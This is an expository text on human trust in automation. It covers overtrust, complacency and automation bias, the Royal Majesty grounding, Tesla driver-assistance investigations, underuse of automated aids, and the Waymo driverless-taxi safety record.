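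People can misuse automation without being reckless. According to Lee and See, misuse occurs when people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" about automation and rely on it inappropriately. For example, a lorry driver who follows a car navigation system to a low bridge may not have been told that the system's routes are meant for cars.

### Overtrust, complacency and automation bias

Discussions of misuse often treat overtrust (an attitude), complacency (a way of dividing attention) and automation bias (a way of making decisions) as the same thing, but each requires different evidence.

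| Term | Meaning | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | Trusting automation more than its ability warrants | She feels sure the system can handle roadworks, but it can't | Her trust and the system's ability |
| Complacency | Monitoring automation too little | She looks up from her phone only every 20 seconds | How often she looked and how often she should have |
| Automation bias | Acting on wrong automated advice, or failing to act because no alarm came | She sees cones in her lane but doesn't brake, because the car has given no warning | What she knew when she decided |

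Trusting automation too much, monitoring it too little and believing it over contradictory evidence can each occur without the others. A driver may trust lane centring too much and still watch the road because the law requires it. Another may distrust it but watch the road too little because her children are fighting in the back seat. A third may check the road as often as she should, see a sign that contradicts the navigation display, and believe the display.

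Researchers do not always distinguish the terms. Merritt and colleagues, for example, treat following a misleading system as a possible result of complacency. Someone who reads that "complacency" caused an accident therefore has to find out whether the operator failed to look, or looked and drew the wrong conclusion.

### Missing failures in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people catch automation failures while doing other work. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

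The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than the varying-reliability group. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

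The participants could evidently recognise a failure when they were looking for one, so the problem was where they directed their attention. Merritt and colleagues describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to manual ones. In eye-tracking research they review, people who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated task. Other researchers moved that task to the centre of the screen, but this did not solve the problem.

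It is less clear that overtrust caused the shift. Merritt and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that complacency is greatest when automation is both highly and constantly reliable, which fits an explanation based on trust. But Parasuraman and colleagues mainly contrast constant with varying reliability, and some of their constant automation had low reliability. People may stop watching a system because it has become predictable, even if they do not think highly of it. An experimenter would have to measure trust as well as detection to tell these explanations apart.

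Having only one task also helps people less in catching failures when failures are very rare. In a later flight simulation, participants had to find one automation failure in a 30-minute session. More of them detected it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, and detection declined in the same way among people who had only a simple visual task. This is closer to the situation of a driver whose lane centring fails once after working for months.

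### Whether complacency is a trait

If some people were complacent by nature, airlines and shipping companies could test for it and give monitoring jobs to others. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the best-known questionnaire for this, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale. In their experiment mentioned earlier, however, people with high complacency scores detected more failures than people with low scores (53.4 against 18.7 per cent).

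That result is too uncertain to show that a complacent disposition helps. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993) describes an experiment with only 24 participants, none of them pilots. The automation's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others, so each percentage comes from a small group in which two or three unusually watchful people could make a large difference.

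Among the experiment's high scorers, however, those with higher complacency scores tended to detect fewer failures, with a correlation of −0.42. If half the participants counted as high scorers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.20, so there may have been no relationship. Singh concludes that complacency scores are modestly related to poor monitoring, while Lee and See cite the percentages as a sign that trusting people may adjust their trust better. There are too few data to decide between these interpretations.

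The scale may also measure the wrong thing. Merritt and colleagues point out that most of its items, such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller", are about trust in particular devices. Someone who prefers ATMs to tellers can still monitor automation carefully.

Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new questionnaire items and tested them online with 475 people. The answers fell into two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about monitoring it. Only the monitoring items were related to how often people said they would check an automated system in imagined situations, with a moderate correlation (0.42 in absolute value). This suggests that attitudes to monitoring matter more than enthusiasm for machines. However, the study did not test prolonged monitoring of a real system, and people's predictions about their own vigilance may be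 wrong.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next evening, in clear weather and with 1,509 people on board, it ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. It was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The accident caused no injuries but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

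The ship's autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. Within about an hour of departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna separated at a connection, perhaps because someone had tripped over it. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and measured speed. Dead reckoning did not allow for the wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west-southwest.

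The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps. It also showed "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) in small letters on a display about three inches high. The receiver stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it.

The autopilot did not detect the change either. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blanks or stop transmitting, not to send estimated positions under a GPS label.

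A separate alarm was meant to detect bad positions. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed readings and were almost identical, so the ship could drift any distance without setting off the alarm.

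The drift of seventeen miles in about 33 hours averaged half a mile an hour. The drift in any one hour was small, but the officers had many chances to notice the total.

| Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|
| The GPS display | Officers read positions from it every hour for their chart, but none noticed "SOL" or "DR" |
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system using land stations | It gave the right position when the ship grounded, but officers had not properly compared it with GPS |
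| Depth alarm | It was at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3, so it could not sound |
| First buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy and did not confirm it by eye; it was probably another buoy, well to the west |
| Second buoy | The second officer did not see it but told the master that he had |
| Lookouts | They reported a yellow light, high red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead; the second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action |
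| Radar | The one set in use showed only the nearest six miles; at 12 miles it would have shown Nantucket |

The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. If the ship drifted steadily, it would have been about 14 miles off its route by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The master had ordered hourly positions plotted on the chart as a check, but they all came from the GPS receiver, so they were bound to agree with the electronic map.

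### How trust and poor displays combined

Most of the officers' trust was learned. The master and chief officer had sailed on the ship since 1992, and the navigation system had proved highly reliable. The NTSB thought this record might have led the officers to believe they no longer needed two independent sources of position.

The second officer, by contrast, had joined the ship on 1 May and had kept watch alone for less than three weeks. He had learned the system on the job from the navigator and chief officer, so his initial trust in it probably came largely from their opinion. He regarded Loran-C as a backup in case GPS failed and did not use it to verify GPS positions. When GPS did fail, he did not know it and so could not switch to Loran-C.

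The crew's experience with GPS failures was also misleading. Earlier failures had usually been obvious because the map jumped about the screen and the position alarm sounded. An officer who had seen this several times could reasonably take a steady map and a silent alarm to mean that all was well. He was relying, in Meyer's sense, on the alarm's silence, but that silence was no evidence of a correct position once both positions came from the same instruments.

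The NTSB calls this habit "primary/backup inversion", Wiener and Curry's term for using a backup warning in place of the main indication. It compares the grounding with a 1987 airliner crash near Detroit, where the crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the position of the flaps and slats. A driver does the same when she stops looking over her shoulder because her car has a blind-spot light.

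In the last two hours, the second officer received correct reports from the lookouts, who were human aids, but he trusted the electronic map over them. This is automation bias because he had the information and still did not act on it. The map was detailed and showed the ship on its route, whereas a distant red light needed interpreting. When the master asked about the missing buoy, the second officer reported it as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

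The master also relied too much on his officers. He came to the bridge repeatedly and asked about both buoys, but he did not verify the position himself, partly because the officers said they had seen the buoys. He thought their reports were an independent check on the machine, but one officer had used the map to identify a radar target and the other had assumed from the GPS that a buoy was there. Someone who trusts a human aid can therefore end up relying on an automated aid's error, which a simple comparison of trust in people and machines would not show.

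A better display could have prevented the accident without any change in the officers' trust. According to the NTSB, an external alarm, or one that kept sounding until someone silenced it, would have alerted them shortly after they left Bermuda. Officers who trusted the automation more cautiously could also have prevented the accident with the same display, because comparing GPS with Loran-C on the second day should have revealed a difference of many miles. The NTSB attributed the accident to overreliance on automation, inadequate training, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

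### Partly automated cars

A driver supervising a partly automated car has a similar job to an officer watching an autopilot, but far less time to correct an error. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, is investigating whether Tesla's self-driving feature gives drivers enough warning, as Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press). The investigation began in 2024 after crashes in fog and other poor visibility, where the feature failed to alert drivers to take control. By July 2026, NHTSA had moved it to a more advanced stage, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

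A driver who waits for such an alert takes its absence to mean that nothing is wrong, as the ship's officers did. In the simulator experiment by Kunze and colleagues, drivers' trust changed with visibility only if they had a display of the car's uncertainty, so fog alone may not make her more careful, even though it should. Many drivers may therefore need the alert most when the car is least able to give it. The absence of an alert doesn't show whether this happened in the crashes under investigation, because that depends on what those drivers were watching and expecting.

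NHTSA opened another investigation in 2025, into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving technology. The incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. NHTSA's records also list 46 special investigations in a decade into crashes involving Tesla's self-driving or driver-assistance technology. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. These counts do not include the miles driven without a crash or separate drivers who trusted the car too much from those who had too little time to react.

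A crash that happens with self-driving software on is not necessarily a case of overtrust. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 travelling at more than 70 miles an hour on a residential street in Katy, Texas, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, but the NTSB reported in July that he had overridden it by pressing hard on the accelerator. If so, he was not relying on the software to control the car's speed when the car accelerated, and the crash is not evidence of misuse. NHTSA's own inquiry was still under way in July.

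A product's name may raise trust before the first drive. Tesla originally called its software "Full Self-Driving", although it was a Level 2 system that drivers had to supervise constantly. Car experts and regulators complained that the name was misleading, and Tesla has since added the word "Supervised" in brackets. A driver who takes the original name literally assumes the car needs no driver, and may regard the instructions to supervise it as a legal formality.

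Complaints about a name do not show how it affects behaviour. Spain and Bliss's radar experiment provides some indirect evidence, since describing an aid as "advanced" rather than "obsolete" could make people follow it more often. A direct test would give drivers the same car and instructions but vary the name, then record their trust before the first drive and where they looked during it.

Experience may be slow to correct a mistaken first impression. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles, on average, a car makes an error that will cause a crash unless the driver steps in. If errors occur at random, a driver who covers 1,000 miles a month has a 90 per cent chance of seeing none in her first month and a 30 per cent chance of seeing none in a year. Under the updating rule described earlier, each uneventful trip moves her trust closer to the maximum.

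Even a year without errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If the car made a dangerous error every 4,000 miles on average, about one driver in 20 would still see none in a year of 12,000 miles. Those miles may also have been easy. A driver who has used the system only in clear weather has learned almost nothing about how it handles fog, but may trust it just as much there.

### Whether "overtrust" blames the operator

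Saying that an operator trusted a machine too much can shift attention away from the people who designed it. Moray and Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" for a similar reason. Parasuraman and Riley accounted for the designers' part with the term "abuse", which they used for automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. They warned that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. The operator's job then tends to be a by-product of the automation, made up of whatever tasks the designers left for a person to do.

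Paying attention to a reliable machine is often hard. The manufacturer of the Royal Majesty's autopilot warned in its instructions that if the system worked faultlessly, "it could happen that the navigator loses interest" in overseeing it. The manufacturer suggested automating the supervision as the next stage of development, but until then it depended on officers to supervise the system.

One way to judge the objection is to ask whether another competent person in the same position would have noticed the failure. Hardly anyone at the console of the Royal Majesty would have heard a one-second chirp from the chart room, so design explains the first missed warning better than overtrust does. But the officers could have caught the error later. They went to the chart room every hour, where a second position receiver was available, and ordinary seamanship required them to confirm buoys and investigate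 unexpected lights. Their confidence in the map helps explain why they did not make these checks.

The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation, but it recommended changes to the equipment as well as to the officers' practices. It asked the cruise line to make its officers use landmarks, depth soundings and more than one source of position. It asked manufacturers for alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them, and for systems that compare readings from independent receivers and alert the crew when they differ.

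The laboratory evidence partly supports each side. Parasuraman and colleagues gave people the same tasks but varied the automation's pattern of reliability, which changed how many failures people caught. The misses therefore depended on what people had learned to expect, as well as on equipment and workload. But people detected failures very efficiently when they had no other tasks, so whoever assigns the tasks shares responsibility for missed failures.

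The objection is stronger for drivers. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, people whose only job was to watch for hazards became worse at detecting them over time. They did worse still when the monitoring was more demanding, and they reported high workload and stress. If attentive volunteers decline within 40 minutes, a carmaker should expect ordinary drivers to do so on a long motorway journey. Those drivers have no second instrument to consult and perhaps a few seconds to respond. Persuading them to trust the car less would help those who look away because they think it needs no supervision, but it would do little for those who already distrust the car and can no longer concentrate.

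## Refusing automation that would help

A driver who never switches on lane centring may be giving up help that would make her safer. Parasuraman and Riley called neglecting or underusing automation "disuse". Disuse is harder to notice than misuse, which includes relying on automation too much. If a driver takes a slow road because her navigation system is off, nobody investigates, and she may never find out there was a faster one.

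### When a refusal is a mistake

Refusing automation is disuse only if the automation would do better in that situation than what the person does instead, and by enough to justify the effort of using it.

Suppose a navigation system saves a driver four minutes on a trip through an unfamiliar town and ten seconds on her way to work, and typing in an address takes half a minute. Leaving the system off is disuse in the unfamiliar town but sensible on the way to work, where typing in the address would take longer than the time saved.

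Whether a driver loses anything by refusing automation depends as much on the alternative as on the automation. If her passenger grew up in the unfamiliar town and can save her five minutes, she loses nothing by following his directions instead of the system's. It also depends on the conditions, since an aid with a good overall record may perform better than she does on the motorway but worse in roadworks.

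### Ignoring an aid known to be better

Moes and colleagues found a clear case of disuse. After 200 trials, students learned that an automated aid had made half as many errors as they had. Following the aid would have halved their errors, but 67 per cent of them still ignored it.

Dzindolet's group found in 2003 that seeing an aid make errors can lead people to distrust it even if it is reliable. People may also notice an aid's errors more easily than their own. For example, a driver notices at once when the system directs her down a road she knows is closed, but not the many times when her own choice of road would have been slower than the system's.

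People can also refuse an aid whose ability they judge correctly because they overrate their own. Moes's students knew how many errors they had made, but they might have expected to improve with practice, or believed they could tell which of their answers were right.

People may also refuse an aid because they feel responsible for the decision. A student who feels obliged to rely on herself, as some did in the 1999 work by Dzindolet's group, may know that the aid is better and still accept a few more errors so that she can decide for herself. That is hardly a mistake if only her own reward is at stake, but it is harder to defend in a driver, whose errors can injure other people.

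The 67 per cent figure does not show how much each of these reasons contributed. Asking the students to predict their own and the aid's errors on the next 200 trials would have helped to separate them. Students who expected to make fewer errors than the aid would have been overrating themselves or underrating it. Any who ignored the aid despite expecting it to do better must have had some other reason.

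### How much help people leave unused

People often follow some of an aid's advice, but less than they should. To measure the shortfall, researchers need to know the best a person and an aid could do together. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) worked out this limit in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* and compared it with what people achieved.

Across three experiments, 113 people judged whether pictures made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The task was hard because the split was about 52 to 48. Each person judged 100 pictures alone and 100 with an automated aid, after practising both ways, and learned after every picture whether the answer was right. The instructions stated, correctly, that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid's answer came with a rating, and answers with higher ratings were more likely to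 be right.

| How the decision is made | Correct answers per 100 |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 84 |
| Participants with the aid | 90 |
| Always copying the aid | 93 |
| Best possible use of the aid's answers without ratings | About 95 |
| Best possible use of the answers and ratings | About 96 |

The best possible results can be calculated from the accuracy of the participants and the aid, assuming their errors were independent. A person and an aid can be more accurate together than the aid alone because they tend to be wrong about different pictures. The ideal method combines the evidence from both, giving more weight to whichever is more accurate.

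For example, suppose the aid answers "blue" with a rating of 0.3. In this task, answers with that rating were right 71 per cent of the time. The picture looks fairly orange to the participant, and pictures that look like this to her are orange 88 per cent of the time. Combining the two gives a 75 per cent chance of orange, so she should overrule the aid. If the aid's rating is 2, its answer is right more than 99 per cent of the time, and she should accept it.

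Participants did better with the aid than without it, so they had not rejected it. But they made about ten errors per 100 pictures, and would have made seven if they had copied all of the aid's answers without looking at the pictures. The effort of using the aid cannot explain the extra errors, because copying takes less effort than judging.

Showing participants the aid's ratings along with its answers made no detectable difference to their performance, and awarding points for correct answers did not clearly help. Participants could have used the ratings by following a simple rule, such as accepting the aid's answer when its rating was high and otherwise trusting their own eyes. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants were avoiding the effort of reading and remembering the ratings. A confidence display like the one McGuirl and Sarter gave their pilots may therefore do little for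 people who have an easier way to decide.

Two accounts of how participants used the aid fit the data about equally well. In one, all participants adjusted their judgements towards the aid's answer, but too little. In the other, each participant accepted the aid's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, ranging from almost none to almost all. Bartlett and McCarley tentatively prefer the first account, partly because people in other detection tasks also adjust their judgements too little.

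A later experiment with 127 people, *Leaving money on the table*, varied the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task. People fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because they did not increase their dependence on the aid enough in either case. If drivers behave the same way, they could lose more by underusing automation as it improves.

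People may also waste more of a machine's advice than of another person's. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reported that people working with an automated aid fell further short of ideal performance than pairs of people did. This could reflect a prejudice against machines, but two people may also find it easier to show each other how sure they are.

### Why disuse lasts

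The participants who judged dots saw the aid's answer on every aided trial and learned whether it was right. A driver who has switched a system off gets no such evidence, so her low opinion of it can last indefinitely.

The updating rule used earlier shows how this happens. Suppose a driver's trust in lane centring is 0.75 and her confidence in her own steering is 0.70, so she uses the system. It makes one error, and with k at 0.2 her trust drops to 0.60, so she switches it off. Two good drives with the system on would bring her trust back to 0.74, enough for her to use it again, but she doesn't get them because she leaves it off.

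Whether a driver uses a system can therefore depend on luck. If lane centring works properly on 95 per cent of trips, about 23 per cent of drivers will see it make an error in their first five trips. If they all stop using it after the first error, they will go on thinking it is a poor system, while other drivers of the same car are satisfied with it.

To break the loop, a driver needs evidence she can get without depending on the system. While she steers, the car could display the path it would have taken. She could also ride with a friend who uses the system, or read independent test results. A demonstration drive works too, provided she agrees to keep the system on long enough to see how it usually performs.

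### False alarms and switched-off assistance

Drivers who ignore a warning system still get evidence of how reliable it is, because it keeps sounding. But much of this evidence can be discouraging, because hazards are rare and even an accurate system may produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose one driving situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and a collision warning sounds in 99 per cent of dangerous situations and 1 per cent of safe ones. In 100,000 situations, it will give 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about nine alarms in ten will be false.

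A driver who switches this system off because most of its alarms are false may be making a mistake. Each true alarm comes with about ten false ones, so the system is worth keeping on if a true alarm prevents more than ten times as much harm as a false one causes. A warning that often prevents a crash easily meets that condition, but a beep about a car that an attentive driver has already seen may not meet it.

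Earlier research suggested that false alarms harm people's performance more than missed hazards do. In an experiment described in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, participants screened simulated baggage, either alone or with a 95 per cent reliable aid, and the aid's false alarms did no more harm than its misses. However, the experiment measured how well people screened bags, and a driver may find false alarms so annoying that she turns off a warning that was helping her.

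The protection a driver loses by switching off assistance depends on the feature. Automatic emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes, according to Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. By that estimate, a typical driver who disables it loses protection against about one crash in eight. Disabling it counts as disuse unless it often brakes for no reason.

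The case for leaving Level 2 systems on is weaker. Supervising partial automation is monotonous and can tire a driver's attention, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. A driver who leaves lane centring off because she concentrates better while steering may lose nothing.

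To measure disuse, researchers would need both to count the drivers who have switched off a feature and to compare crash rates with the feature on and off, among similar drivers on similar roads.

### The safety record of driverless taxis

A passenger in a driverless taxi has no supervising to do, so the question is whether the car drives better than the alternative. Waymo says that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune).

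According to Waymo's data, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Its cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58. The analysis counts crashes regardless of fault and gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

It also assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have had about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes.

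IIHS reached a similar figure in July 2026, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and about 50 million driverless miles. After excluding incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, it found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo's cars had driven few miles, their crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The check is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage data.

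Both comparisons use an average human driver, which includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A passenger's alternative may be a sober taxi driver, and Waymo knows of no public data for comparing its cars with taxis. But the average driver's injury-crash rate is 5.6 times that of Waymo's cars, so a taxi driver would have to be more than five times as safe as average to match them.

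Waymo's cars have also not driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths when deaths are counted separately from serious injuries. The figures combine many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that this makes firm conclusions difficult, because today's car may differ from the one that drove many of those miles.

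### What the public thinks of them

Most Americans do not trust driverless cars. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports that in polls by AAA, a US motoring organisation, 15 per cent of respondents would have trusted a self-driving car in 2022, 9 per cent in 2024 and 13 per cent in 2025. The market-research firm JD Power (2026) found that fewer than one in four people were comfortable riding in one. TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, from the University of Texas, reports that 25 per cent of the 8,567 people surveyed were comfortable riding in one alone.

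These figures do not show whether people trust a human driver more. YouGov came closer when it polled 1,002 American adults on which taxi they would choose if price and convenience were the same. Seventy-eight per cent chose the one with a human driver, which would be the more dangerous choice on the streets where Waymo's record applies.

Some people refuse automation for reasons unrelated to safety. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reports that 73 per cent of people in Britain are uneasy about driverless cars. The main fear there is job losses, according to Jervis (2026) in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. In an American survey described in CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem*, 42 per cent of people remained opposed even if assured that the cars were completely safe. A passenger can judge a driverless car's safety correctly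 and still accept a small extra risk to keep a taxi driver in work.

During 2026, Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while more of them were willing to consider riding with it, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*.

### Where refusing a ride is disuse

The clearest case of disuse is a passenger in Phoenix or Los Angeles who is worried about safety but chooses a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same price. The evidence that driverless taxis are safer is much weaker elsewhere. Waymo's figures include no significant snow, for example, so they give no reason to trust its cars on an icy street. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

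Someone who turns down a driverless taxi and takes the train may also be safer than in either kind of taxi. Fitzgerald (2026), writing for Streetsblog, cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transport passengers.

Even where the driverless car is safer, the benefit of a single ride is small. The difference between the two injury-crash rates is 3.1 per million miles, so choosing Waymo for a five-mile trip prevents about one injury crash in 65,000 trips. A passenger may reasonably take a human-driven taxi that will arrive ten minutes sooner. But Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. If each were five miles long and replaced a trip with an average driver, together they would prevent about eight injury crashes a week. Some of the people spared would be pedestrians and cyclists, whom a passenger may not consider.

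Reimer thinks passengers expect the technology to work perfectly, and that they shouldn't. He also believes driverless cars will have to be far safer than human drivers to become widespread. He may be right about public opinion, but using that standard to choose a taxi leads to disuse, because a passenger who waits for a perfect machine meanwhile rides with drivers who crash more often.

### Freeways, roadworks and recalls

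Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven too few freeway miles for a fair test. The 82 per cent figure therefore gave passengers no direct evidence about freeway rides, which Waymo began offering in California in November 2025. By late 2026, the company had allowed freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

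On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. According to Sataua, it had already done so in May after similar incidents, and had gradually resumed the rides from late July.

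The latest incidents were good grounds for refusing a freeway ride, even though Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. There was no crash record to weigh against them, and the cars had kept entering construction zones after the company tried to correct the problem. Cars running the same software can also repeat the same mistake, as three of them did that day. A regulator that waited for a clear rise in crashes would have acted only after people were hurt.

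The ban left the cars running on city streets, where the evidence is better. A passenger who responds by giving up city rides as well may be generalising too far. City streets also have roadworks, so the weakness could matter there, but the record up to June already includes any crashes it had caused on those streets.

Waymo has also issued recalls to fix faults in its software. A recall confirms that a fault exists, but a passenger needs to know how often it causes harm. The older record is a poor guide to the safety of current cars if the fault often causes crashes in them, but if it rarely does, the cars may still be much safer than the alternative.

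### Whether riding changes trust

In February 2026, only 5 per cent of American adults said they had ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), so any trust the rest have in these cars is still initial trust.

TBD National Center found that people who have ridden in a self-driving car are about three times as likely as others to feel comfortable riding in one alone. Riding may have reassured them, but people who were already comfortable are also more likely to try it. To separate these explanations, researchers could recruit people who have never ridden in one, offer free rides to a random half, and later ask everyone how much they trust the cars.

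Even if riding increases trust, passengers learn little about safety from it. At the rates above, someone who rides 1,000 miles a year has a 99.9 per cent chance of going the year without an injury crash in Waymo's cars, and a 99.6 per cent chance with average human drivers. A year of uneventful rides would therefore be almost as likely in a car more than five times as dangerous. Passengers can learn from riding whether the car brakes smoothly and whether they feel sick, but they need the published record to learn how often it crashes.

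Knowing more about the technology may not reassure people either. In JD Power's surveys, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43 per cent in 2024 to 58 per cent in 2026, yet few were comfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car. This is weak evidence about whether knowing the cars' crash record would reassure people, since someone can define a driverless car without knowing that record.

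Reimer argues that companies would earn more trust by being open about their cars' limits, including their need for remote staff to help when a car is stuck. In Dzindolet's 2003 studies, explaining why an aid might err increased trust even when the aid did not deserve it. Openness could therefore increase passengers' trust whether or not a company's cars were safe.
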